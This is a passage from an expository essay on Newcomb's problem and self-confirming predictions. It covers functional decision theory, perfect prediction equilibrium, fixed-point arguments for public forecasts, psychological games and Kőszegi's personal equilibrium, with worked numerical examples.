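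An unpredictable coin helps in the game with X and Y, as it did in "Dicing with Death". It raises the player's chance of the million from 5 percent to 50, so the game has a good answer for anyone who has a coin, even though deliberation alone goes in a circle. The coin doesn't help the Irrational Man. Tossing it wouldn't earn the bonus if doing so were rational, and Adam would get $15 on average, less than the $20 he gets by taking both boxes. The coin doesn't help in the card game either, where both words are false however the player picks one.

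Goldstein and Cave recommend that anyone who wants the Newcomb jackpot of $1,010,000 toss a coin, taking both boxes on heads and one on tails. They say that the predictor can then do no better than guess at random, so the player has one chance in four of winning the jackpot. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, only about one ordinary contestant in 200 wins it. The player has to obey the coin even when it lands tails and she misses the jackpot, because the predictor would spot someone who intended to cheat. If she doesn't trust herself, she can ask the organisers not to consult her after the toss.

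If the four outcomes are equally likely, the strategy earns her $505,000 on average, compared with $990,000 for taking one box without a coin. Her one-in-four chance of the jackpot also depends on how the predictor treats people who toss coins. Any prediction about a fair coin is right half the time, so the predictor loses no accuracy by always predicting that they will take both boxes. The second box is then always empty, and she can't win the jackpot. Goldstein and Cave mention this response and set it aside as a different version of the game, but it is close to Nozick's original rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who lets a random event decide.

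Using a coin is least convincing in the toxin puzzle, because a coin can't give Harry an intention. Goldstein and Cave suggest that he sincerely intend to drink the toxin but flip a coin to decide where. If he is lucky, he will end up in a crowded nightclub, where somebody may knock the vial out of his hand. But if he uses the coin because he hopes for a spill, it's doubtful that he fully intends to drink. They make the same point about a man who trains his cat to trip him.

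### Two models of one problem

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, think that the problem is badly specified and that this makes it look paradoxical. (Gregory Benford, a physicist, had often discussed it with Newcomb himself.) Let y be the player's choice and g the prediction. The probability of any combination of the two can be written in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

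P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

A player called Fearful uses the first formula. The predictor fixes P(g | y), which is how often the prediction matches each choice, and she controls only P(y). If the predictor is accurate, her best choice is to take one box. A second player, Realist, uses the second formula. The predictor fixes P(g), and she chooses independently of the prediction, so P(y | g) is the same for every g. Her best choice is to take both boxes.

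Each player has the right answer to her own game, but Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α whichever way the player chooses, and she takes both boxes with probability z. If her choice is independent of the prediction, the odds of her taking both must be the same after either prediction:

αz / ((1 − α)(1 − z)) = (1 − α)z / (α(1 − z))

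Unless z is 0 or 1, this requires α² = (1 − α)², so α must be one half. If the predictor is better than chance, the player isn't free to choose whatever independent mixture of acts she likes. And if she is certain to take one box, or certain to take both, that determines how often the predictor makes each prediction, which Realist assumed was up to the predictor. They conclude that Newcomb's question "is not properly posed", and that it has a unique answer once we know which game the player is in.

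The algebra is right, but both models are incomplete. Suppose 1,000 people play, and before the game 500 have a settled disposition to take one box and 500 to take both. The being reads these dispositions perfectly and fills the boxes. Later, 1 percent of each group chooses against their disposition.

| Disposition the being read | What the player did | Players | Each received |
|---|---|---|---|
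| One box | Took one box | 495 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Took both | 5 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Took both | 495 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Took one box | 5 | $0 |

The prediction is right for 99 percent of those who took one box and 99 percent of those who took both, as Fearful assumes. Nobody's choice affected what was in the boxes, as Realist wants to say. These claims are compatible because a player's disposition leads to both the prediction and the choice. Realist's only mistake was to express "my choice doesn't affect the prediction" as "my choice is statistically independent of the prediction".

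The example contains no contradiction or regress, and it specifies everything about the boxes. On average, people who took one box received $990,000 and people who took both received $11,000. But every player who took one box would have received $1,000 more by taking both. Evidential and causal theorists can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which of these facts should guide the next player.

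## The view that guess and act should be chosen together as one rule

In the example of 1,000 players, a player's disposition led to both the prediction and her choice. Causal and evidential theorists evaluate the choice, but some other writers evaluate the disposition. They think a player should choose a *rule* that gives an act for each situation she might face, and then follow it. A predictor makes its forecast by working out her rule rather than the single act, so her act can depend on the forecast without creating a circle.

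### When the player sees the prediction first

The test case is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, a version from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. In its simplest form, the predictor decides whether to fill Box 2 as it did in the original problem, but the player sees what is in the box before she chooses, so she in effect knows the prediction.

Her rule has to cover both a full Box 2 and an empty one. With two possible acts in each case, there are four possible rules. Each is a response function like those in the first section, except that the predictor writes the guess.

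| Her rule | If the predictor expects one box | If the predictor expects both | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | She takes one | She takes one | One box |
| Always take both | She takes both | She takes both | Both boxes |
| One if the million is there, both if it isn't | She takes one | She takes both | Either |
| Both if the million is there, one if it isn't | She takes both | She takes one | None |

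A player who follows the last rule takes one box only if the million is absent, and so falsifies every prediction, as in the contrary game. No predictor can be 99 percent accurate about her. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the problem doesn't depend on what causes what. Suppose someone claims only that Box 2 is full in 99 percent of the cases where players take one box, and empty in 99 percent of the cases where they take both. That claim is still false of anyone who follows the last rule.

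Christopher Meacham dealt with this by stipulating that nobody may follow such a rule. But the rule is easy to follow, so the ban looks arbitrary.

### Forecasting the response to a full box

MacDermott and colleagues adopt the other solution, which is to change what the predictor forecasts. The predictor now puts the million in Box 2 if it expects that the player *would take only that box on seeing the million there*. If she follows the last rule, the predictor foresees that she would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves Box 2 empty. She then takes the empty box and gets nothing. The forecast was correct, although she never saw the million.

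Suppose the predictor is right about this response 99 percent of the time, whatever rule the player follows. A player who takes one box if the million is there and both boxes if it isn't then has a 99 percent chance of $1,000,000 and a 1 percent chance of $1,000, an average of $990,010.

| Her rule | With a perfect predictor | With a 99 percent predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
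| Always take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One if the million is there, both if it isn't | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Both if the million is there, one if it isn't | $0 | $10,010 |

Every rule now has a definite value, but "accurate" has changed meaning. A bystander who only compared the contents of Box 2 with what people took would think the predictor was very bad at predicting followers of the last rule.

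MacDermott and colleagues use graphs to explain why this works. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and the arrows may not form a loop. If the prediction depended on the act, an arrow would run from the act to the prediction. But the player sees the prediction before she acts, so another arrow would run from the prediction to the act, forming a loop. A *mechanised* causal graph adds a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of an act is the player's decision rule. Arrows now run from the rule to both the prediction and the act, and from the prediction to the act, so there is no loop.

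To evaluate a rule, the player changes the rule in the graph and lets both the prediction and the act follow:

W(rule) = Σ P(prediction | rule) × payment(the rule's act, prediction)

She also has to choose the rule without taking into account what she has seen. If she takes it as given that the million is there, any rule that has her take both boxes pays $1,001,000, so choosing a rule is no different from choosing an act. MacDermott and colleagues call ignoring what she has seen *updatelessness*. The evidential theorist doesn't ignore it. She takes only Box 2 when she can't see inside it, because taking both boxes would be evidence that the million isn't there. Once she can see the million, that reason is gone, and she takes both.

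### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the best-known theory of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat an agent as running a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs and aims and returns an act. On their theory, she should ask which output of that function would lead to the best result.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Both calculators show 7336, and neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the prediction *subjunctively depends* on the agent's function, so when she imagines the function giving a different output, she should imagine a different prediction too.

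Suppose such an agent, called Fiona, sees the million in Box 2. She can expect $990,010 if her function returns "one box" for this observation and $11,000 if it returns "both", so she leaves the $1,000. She knows the million is there, but she thinks that if her function returned "both" for this observation, she would probably be looking at an empty box instead.

Taking one box doesn't require the mathematical function. MacDermott and colleagues note that a causal theorist who chose among rules, ignoring what she had seen, would also take one box, because the predictor reads her disposition and a different disposition would cause a different prediction. The function matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a duplicate. Fiona cooperates because she and her duplicate run the same function, but this causal theorist doesn't, because her disposition has no effect on her duplicate's.

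Fiona also doesn't choose an act just because it would be good news. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether it's true and sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. An evidential theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying then proves that the house has no termites. Fiona refuses, because her rule affects when the letter comes but not whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is 10 percent, a rule of paying costs $100,900 on average and a rule of refusing costs $100,000.

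The man in Damascus also stops going back and forth between staying and leaving if he chooses his guess and his act together as one rule. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the trip costs $1,000 and Death always predicts correctly. Fiona, their agent who reasons this way, expects to meet Death in whichever city she chooses, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

Levinstein and Soares defend the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in a philosophy journal. They list Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 and a 2012 paper by Spohn among the theory's forerunners. Spohn had earlier denied that choosers have credences about their own acts, but in the 2012 paper he argued that causal theorists should take one box.

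The theory's weak point is that Fiona has to imagine her function returning something other than what it does. If it returns "one box" on seeing the million, that is a mathematical fact, and asking what would happen if it returned "both" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Agents that try to prove facts about their own choices face a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities and call this the theory's main drawback. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say how an agent could find out, even in principle, which things depend on her function. They suggest an evidential theory that chooses among rules as an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary probabilities.

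### Perfect prediction equilibrium

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) apply a related idea to games in which players move in turn. They ask which course of play could come about even if everyone had known it from the start. A *perfect prediction equilibrium* is a self-confirming guess about the whole game, meaning a path through the game that no player wants to leave after foreseeing it.

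They find it by crossing off outcomes, using two principles. First, they cross off an outcome if a player on the way to it, having foreseen it, could switch to another branch where every remaining outcome is better for him. Second, a player takes a branch if every remaining outcome on it is better for him than every remaining outcome elsewhere.

Their smallest example is an exchange between Peter and Mary. If Peter stays out, both get 0. If he trusts Mary, she can cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. Game theorists normally reason backward from the last move. Mary would cheat to get 2 rather than 1, so Peter stays out.

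Suppose everyone foresees that Peter will trust Mary and Mary will cheat. Peter would get −1, so he stays out and the prediction fails, which rules out that outcome. If Peter trusts Mary, the only outcome left is that she cooperates and both get 1. Staying out would give him 0, so he trusts her. Foreseeing this gives Peter no reason to change his move.

Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists if the game is finite, each player sees all earlier moves, chance plays no part, and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. For games in which the players move at the same time, Fourny defines a counterpart and finds that it is unique if it exists, but that some games have none.

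Mary's step is doubtful because, when her turn comes, Peter has already trusted her and she can still take the 2. Fourny and colleagues answer that she regards herself as transparent to Peter. If she were going to cheat, he would have foreseen it and she wouldn't have a turn, so she rules cheating out. But she does have a turn, and nothing stops her from cheating. The theory also assumes nothing about what players do once somebody leaves the path. The proof therefore identifies the outcome that players who all reason this way could foresee, but it doesn't settle whether Mary has a good reason to turn down the 2 when she could take it.

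### Back to the matching and contrary games

When a player writes her own guess, her rule covers what to write and what to press after each word. The matching game with the $4 bonus can serve as a one-player version of Fourny and colleagues' games. If she foresaw writing RIGHT and pressing LEFT, for $0, she would write LEFT instead, which pays at least $4 whatever she then presses. That outcome goes, and writing RIGHT now leads to $14, more than she can get after LEFT. (Without the bonus, two outcomes tie at $10 and the proof of a single equilibrium doesn't apply.)

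The contrary game has ties as well, but a $1 bonus for pressing RIGHT removes them.

| She writes | She presses LEFT | She presses RIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT | $10 | $16 |
| RIGHT | $15 | $11 |

If she foresaw writing LEFT and pressing LEFT, she would write RIGHT instead, which pays at least $11. The only remaining outcome after writing LEFT is the $16 from pressing RIGHT, so she writes LEFT and presses RIGHT. The game has a perfect prediction equilibrium even though either written prediction would turn out false, because she foresees the whole plan, including the false prediction.

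A player who chooses each move as it comes, looking one move ahead, gets the same results as one who chooses her guess and act together as one rule, because nobody acts on the rule before she writes her guess. The choice between the two methods does make a difference if somebody else writes the guess.

Suppose a predictor knows a player's rule for choosing a button. The predictor writes LEFT or RIGHT, aiming to be correct, and shows her the word before she presses. In the matching game with the $4 bonus, if her rule is to match the word, either prediction would be correct, so the predictor may write LEFT and leave her with $10. If her rule is to press RIGHT whatever she sees, only RIGHT would be correct, so the predictor writes RIGHT and she gets $14. This works only if she would press RIGHT even after seeing LEFT, when doing so would get her $4 and pressing LEFT would get her $10.

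In the contrary game, either word this predictor writes will be wrong, and the player collects her $15. The predictor can correctly forecast that she would press RIGHT on seeing LEFT and LEFT on seeing RIGHT, but the card has room for only one word.

### Programs that learn a rule

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act. The standard methods assume that the program's surroundings respond to its acts and not to its *policy*, the field's word for its rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, when this assumption fails, programs that learn a value for each act can settle only on ratifiable policies. In Newcomb's problem, such programs can settle only on taking both boxes.

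Aryal and colleagues built a program that evaluates whole policies. It calculates each policy's expected reward under the least favourable of a set of hypotheses about its surroundings, then picks the policy with the highest result. They report that it finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperforms agents that follow the classical decision theories there.

How it learns from observations is more relevant here. An ordinary learner drops possibilities that an observation has ruled out. This program keeps the value its policy would have had in them and adds it to the total, so a plan that looked best beforehand doesn't look worse halfway through. Fiona likewise counts the empty box she might have faced. But the program is a proof of concept for simple problems, and its Newcomb result covers only the ordinary version, with a closed box. It shows that a program can choose by policy,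 which is not in dispute, but not whether someone looking at the million should leave the thousand.

### Once the million is in view

A philosopher who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal disagrees with this view in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you by revealing a secret unless you make a single $1 payment, and you know that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. The referee objects that "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," and finds the refusal insane.

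Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in a case with larger sums. A blackmailer demands $1,000 from Fiona to stop a leak that would cost Fiona $1,000,000. The blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay, but there is a 0.0009 probability that she wrongly expects this of someone who would refuse. A rule of refusing therefore costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a rule of paying. So Fiona refuses even after she receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $999,000 more than paying. If the error rate were above 0.1 percent, she would pay.

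They defend this with an argument from precommitment. Causal and evidential theorists would both gladly commit in advance to taking one box if they see the million. If making that commitment is rational, they argue, so is predictably acting as though you had made it, which saves the trouble of arranging it. They also point out that an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in Box 2. It would be strange for a rational person to pay to avoid free information, and Fiona never needs to.

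The precommitment argument overlooks a difference in timing. Binding yourself before the prediction changes the prediction, but once you see the million, leaving the $1,000 only reduces what you take home. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that 99 out of 100 people who would take both boxes never see the million, so the causal theorist's advice about what to do when you see it is nearly useless to those who follow it. Their main argument is that people who reason like Fiona end up with more money.

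The referee answers that this depends on which players you compare. Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. Among everyone who plays, Fiona's rule is worth $990,010 and taking both is worth $11,000. An engineer deciding what kind of agent to build would make the second comparison, and the referee accepts that this is sensible. But even an engineer couldn't always choose Fiona, since somebody might reward causal theorists and punish everyone who reasons like her.

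Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the result depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem. They haven't managed to define fairness precisely. One obstacle is a game that punishes anyone who does the same as a copy of Fiona, which is the contrary game with her copy writing the guess. Its rule is based only on behaviour, but Fiona always loses, while a causal theorist might win.

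Someone can also resist blackmail without giving up causal decision theory. If a proud man would rather see himself and the blackmailer both ruined than pay, then refusing has the best effects by his own preferences, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone. The referee would build an agent with such motives and thinks evolution may have done much the same with people. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but the referee believes that situations like that practically never arise. That may be less true of artificial agents, which MacDermott and colleagues expect to meet such cases often because other agents can copy or inspect their code.

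## Does a guess that comes true always exist?

No one-word guess comes true in the contrary game, but perhaps only because the player can't give a probability. Suppose she instead writes p, her guess at the chance that she'll do a certain act, A, and let f(p) be the chance that she does A after writing p. The guess comes true if f(p) = p. A single act can't show whether it did, since a player who writes 0.7 and then does A may have been right or wrong about the chance. But a p that satisfies f(p) = p exists for a large class of functions f.

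### Why a continuous response must meet the diagonal

In a square with the guess p along the bottom and the chance of A up the side, both from 0 to 1, the response function f is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. The guess comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal from bottom left to top right, because the chance equals the guess there. At the left edge the diagonal is at the bottom of the square, so the curve starts on or above it. At the right edge the diagonal is at the top, so the curve ends on or below it. If the curve is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if f is continuous, f(p) − p must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

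This holds even for a player who tends to defy her own guesses. Suppose

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If she writes p, her chance of doing A is 0.9 − 0.6p, which falls from 0.9 at p = 0 to 0.3 at p = 1. Her guess comes true when p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so p = 0.5625. A falling curve like this one meets the diagonal, where the chance equals the guess, only once. A rising curve may meet it several times, as f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ does at 0, 0.5 and 1.

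With three acts, a guess is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1. Each list is a point in a triangle, and each corner of the triangle stands for certainty about one act. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from the triangle to itself maps at least one point to itself. The same is true for any number of acts, and for any closed, bounded set that is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

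For example, a player choosing among LEFT, MIDDLE and RIGHT might play MIDDLE with the probability she guessed for LEFT, RIGHT with the probability she guessed for MIDDLE, and LEFT with the probability she guessed for RIGHT. This rotates the triangle of possible guesses by a third of a turn. Only the centre stays put, so the only guess that comes true is one third for each action. If the rules barred her from writing anything close to the centre, the set of allowed guesses would have a hole in it, and none of them would come true.

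### Announcing the guess again and again

Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a method for finding the guess. One obvious method is to try a guess, work out the chance that would follow, use that chance as the next guess, and repeat. The table shows the results for f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p and for a steeper response, f(p) = 1.35 − 1.4p, where results above 1 count as 1 and results below 0 count as 0. Each function's only fixed point is 0.5625, and both sequences start close to it.

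| Announcement | f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p | f(p) = 1.35 − 1.4p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.554 | 0.460 |
| 5 | 0.567 | 0.707 |
| 6 | 0.560 | 0.361 |
| 7 | 0.564 | 0.845 |
| 8 | 0.561 | 0.167 |
| 9 | 0.563 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.562 | 0.000 |

In the middle column, each error is 0.6 times as large as the one before and on the opposite side of the fixed point, so the announcements approach 0.5625. In the right-hand column, each error is 1.4 times as large as the one before, so the announcements move away from the fixed point and end up alternating between 1 and 0. A true guess exists in both cases, but this method finds it only when the slope at the fixed point is between −1 and 1.

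Smaller steps fix the problem. If each new announcement is halfway between the old one and the response to it, the steep sequence goes 0.600, 0.555, 0.564 and settles quickly. Skyrms's index of caution had the same effect on the man in Damascus. A player who knows the formula for f can solve the equation instead.

### A player who jumps

No guess comes true for a player who does A exactly when p is below 0.5. If she writes any number below 0.5, she is certain to do A, and if she writes 0.5 or more, she is certain not to. Her curve runs along the top of the square, drops to the bottom at 0.5 and stays there, so it crosses the diagonal without touching it.

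Whether randomising helps depends on why she behaves this way. Suppose A pays her $10 × (1 − p) and the alternative pays $10 × p. She does A when p is below 0.5 because it pays more. At exactly 0.5 both acts pay $5, so any chance of doing A, from 0 to 1, is an equally good response. On the graph, these responses form a vertical line that joins the two pieces of the curve and meets the diagonal at the centre of the square. If she writes 0.5 and tosses a fair coin to choose, her guess comes true.

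Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to cases like this, where a guess may have a whole set of responses. It guarantees that some guess is among its own responses if three conditions hold:

- every guess has at least one response;
- the set of responses to each guess is convex;
- if a series of guesses approaches p, and responses to them approach r, then r is a response to p.

*Projective Expected Utility* (2008) points out that John Nash proved every finite game has an equilibrium by checking that the players' best responses meet these conditions. The second condition depends on the player being able to randomise. If she could only do A or not do A, her responses to a guess of 0.5 would be to do A with probability 0 or 1, so the guess would still be false.

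The theorem guarantees only that some best response to a guess of 0.5 makes the guess true. A player who guesses 0.5 earns $5 however she mixes her actions, so the payments give her no reason to use a fair coin rather than a loaded one. She also has no reason to guess 0.5, since she could write 0, do A and collect $10.

The third condition also fails in the most natural extension of the contrary game. Suppose that a guess of 0.5 or more counts as predicting LEFT and a lower guess counts as predicting RIGHT, with $10 for a match and $15 for a mismatch as before. At 0.5, pressing RIGHT pays $15 and pressing LEFT pays $10, so she won't toss a coin to decide, which would cost her $2.50 on average. Her best response is LEFT just below 0.5 but switches to RIGHT at 0.5. No guess comes true, even though she may write any probability and can choose her action at random. Allowing her to write probabilities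 helps only if the payments change gradually with the guess.

### Forecasts that the public reads

The fixed-point argument comes from a debate about public forecasts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies, and other writers began to ask whether social scientists could ever publish a correct forecast, given that people may react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's theorem to argue that social scientists could.

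Palacio-Vera (2023) describes Grunberg and Modigliani's model in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. A forecaster publishes a price P for a commodity. Suppliers who read it revise the price they expect, and the market then arrives at a price R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, there is some P for which R(P) = P, and publishing that P makes it come true. Prices, unlike probabilities, have no natural maximum, so without the bound the market price could always be a dollar above the forecast, and no forecast would be right. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the hard part of social forecasting is working out what will happen in the first place, and that publishing the forecast adds no further obstacle in principle.

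Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls in 1954. Voters may rally to a candidate who leads in a poll, or desert her. If she receives a share 0.9 − 0.6p of the vote when the published poll puts her share at p, a pollster who publishes 56.25 percent will be right.

One objection is that Simon should not have used continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers. This is correct, and it can matter. Suppose that a candidate in a town of 100 voters gets 51 votes if the forecast is 50 or fewer, and 50 votes if the forecast is 51 or more. Every whole-number forecast is then wrong, but forecasts of 50 and 51 miss by only one vote, which is an acceptable error for a poll. The error is serious only if many voters switch at the same point. If all 100 vote for her when the forecast is below 50, and none do when it is 50 or more, every forecast misses by at least 50 votes.

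The objection is much stronger against a player guessing her own act than against Simon, because she is like an electorate of one. Her single act can't be 56 percent A. Her *chance* of doing A can vary smoothly with her guess, but something has to make it vary, such as a coin or an unsteady temper. Suppose the player who switches at 0.5 instead has a switching point that depends on her mood and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Her chance of A then falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over that range, so the guess 0.5 comes true even though she never randomises on purpose. That guess would be hard to find by repeated announcement because the line is so steep that someone who began at 0.51 would go to 0.45, then 0.75, then 0.

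A crowd's response to a forecast can change smoothly even if each member switches abruptly, much like the player in the contrary game, because members can switch at different points. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. A driver who avoids whichever road she expects to be busy is a hermit, and a depositor who joins a bank run is a tracker. Each has a threshold at which she switches. If drivers' thresholds for using a tunnel are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, a forecast that a share p will use it leads a share of 1 − p to use it, so a forecast of 50 percent comes true.

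The theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, which no list of successful forecasts could do. This answers another complaint about the proof, that it is redundant because public election forecasts have sometimes come true. Those forecasts are a reason to believe only that a correct forecast is possible in some elections.

A more practical difficulty is that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model needs to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe her. Suppose the voters give the poll only half weight and would otherwise have expected the candidate to get 30 percent. The candidate's share becomes 0.9 − 0.6 × (0.5p + 0.15), or 0.81 − 0.3p, and the correct forecast is about 62.3 percent instead of 56.25. Palacio-Vera remarks that a correct forecast may exist without forecasters ever finding it. He also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild in which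 farmers' output responds to expected prices. The price swings die down if the public forecast is perfect and certain stability conditions hold, but the price never settles at its equilibrium if the forecast is less than perfect.

In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, so the forecaster needs to know less. When there are enough hermits, she can make a correct public forecast wherever a correct private one is possible, even if she doesn't know how many people believe her. When everyone is a tracker and believes her fully, she can publish a correct forecast even if she couldn't have made one in private, because the forecast itself coordinates people's actions. For example, if people believe an announcement of a bank run, they start one, just as predicting either word in the matching game makes that prediction come true.

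Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. The conditions for a fixed point can therefore fail even when no one in the economy is especially contrary.

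### Psychological games

So far the player has written down her guess, except in the brain scanner game, which used what she believed instead. Economists have built two theories for problems where beliefs play this role. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced one of them, psychological game theory. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) lists emotions, reciprocity and concern for other people's opinions among the motives that call for such a theory.

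The beliefs may be about acts, about other people's beliefs about acts, and so on. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) explains that these layers must be consistent with one another, since more than one of them contains information about the same belief. At an equilibrium, each player does what is best for her given the beliefs, and the beliefs are correct, so everyone expects the strategies that the players actually follow, everyone knows that everyone expects them, and so on. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) notes that to test whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, one needs to look only at the beliefs that match it in this way.

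An equilibrium exists if each player has a finite number of acts, may randomise among them, and has payoffs that change continuously with the beliefs. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Any set of strategies has matching beliefs, and each player has best responses given those beliefs. The mapping from strategies to best responses satisfies the theorem's conditions, so some set of strategies is a best response to its own matching beliefs.

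Randomising can be necessary even when only one person acts. Suppose a man is taking his wife to dinner at one of two restaurants and wants to surprise her. His payoff is the probability she gave to the restaurant he doesn't choose. If she is sure they're going to the Thai place, he earns 0 by taking her there and 1 by taking her to the Italian one, and the reverse holds if she is sure of the Italian one. No definite choice can therefore be an equilibrium, because she would expect it and he would then prefer to switch. If she thinks each restaurant equally likely, he earns 0.5 either way, and tossing a coin makes her expectation correct.

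Randomising helps less when you can change your mind later. Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, considers an executioner who wants the day of the hanging to surprise the prisoner as much as possible. A random schedule would surprise him, but the executioner can't commit to one, and the prisoner knows the executioner might change his mind. In the end the executioner can't surprise him at all. Geanakoplos finds a similar disadvantage in Newcomb's problem, where the extra option of taking both boxes leaves the player worse off because it changes the prediction.

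### Personal equilibrium

*Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2010) adapts the idea to a single person at two times. In the first period, the person forms an expectation about what will happen. In the second, she can no longer change that expectation, and she makes the choice that is best for her given it. A plan is a *personal equilibrium* if, having expected to carry it out, she would want to do so. It is a self-confirming guess, held as an expectation instead of written down.

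Some people have several plans that they would carry out if they expected to. Consider the case of a shopper who minds losses more than she enjoys gains. If she expects to buy a pair of shoes, going home without them feels like a loss. If she expects not to buy them, spending the money feels like a loss. Over a range of prices, she does whichever she expected.

In some games, a guess that comes true exists, but the player would do better if she could make a different guess and stick to it. Kőszegi describes a diner who gets 2 if she expects a light meal and eats one, and 1 if she expects a heavy meal and eats one. If she expects a light meal but eats a heavy one, she gets 3, so she knows she wouldn't stick to a light meal and can't expect one. If she expects a heavy meal, eating a light one gives her 0, so she eats the heavy one. Her only personal equilibrium is to expect and eat a heavy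 meal, which gives her 1.

Kőszegi's example with no equilibrium in definite plans has four options, which can stand for ways an athlete might approach her recovery from knee surgery. Each row gives her payoffs if she expected the option on the left.

| Expected | Trains with a trainer | Trains hard alone | Doesn't train | Trains half-heartedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | 12 | **13** | 10 | 11 |
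| Hard alone | 14 | 16 | 15 | **17** |
| No training | **5** | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Half-hearted | **10** | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The bold figure in each row marks her best choice given that expectation, which is never the choice she expected to make. If she expects to use a trainer, she'd rather train hard alone. If she expects to train hard alone, she'd rather make a half-hearted effort. If she expects to make a half-hearted effort or not to train at all, she'd rather use a trainer.

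Allowing her to choose at random restores an equilibrium. Suppose that when she is unsure what she'll do, her payoff from each choice is the average of the figures in its column, weighted by the probabilities she expects. If she expects to use a trainer, train hard alone or train half-heartedly with probability one third each, then using a trainer gives her (12 + 14 + 10)/3 = 12. The other two also give 12, while not training gives about 11.3. She is therefore willing to choose among the three at random with equal chances, and if she does, her expectation is correct.

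Removing an option can also restore an equilibrium. Without the trainer, her only equilibrium in definite plans is not to train, with a payoff of 4. Without the half-hearted option, it is to train hard alone, with a payoff of 16. She never uses the trainer in that second case, but if she expected not to train, she would go to the trainer instead, so that expectation can't come true. Which guesses come true can therefore depend on options the agent never takes.

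Kőszegi proves that a personal equilibrium exists if the second-period choices form a convex set, which they do when the person can randomise among her options. He also assumes that the set is closed and bounded in a suitable sense and that payoffs are continuous. The proof uses a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces, because her expectation may cover infinitely many outcomes.

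The brain scanner game has a personal equilibrium of this kind if the scanner pays according to how strongly the player expects each act. Let x be her act credence for LEFT. Pressing LEFT is worth 10x + 15(1 − x) = 15 − 5x, and pressing RIGHT is worth 10 + 5x. Both are worth $12.50 at x = 0.5. If she firmly expects to press one button, the other is worth more, so she can't keep that expectation. She can keep an even expectation if she is willing to choose at random.

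Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have argued that when there are several equilibria, a person should be able to adopt the best plan she would actually carry out, which they call her *preferred* personal equilibrium. Kőszegi is more cautious in the 2010 paper, where a pessimist who has become too listless to study or exercise fulfils her own low expectations and may not be able to switch to the optimistic equilibrium just because it's better.

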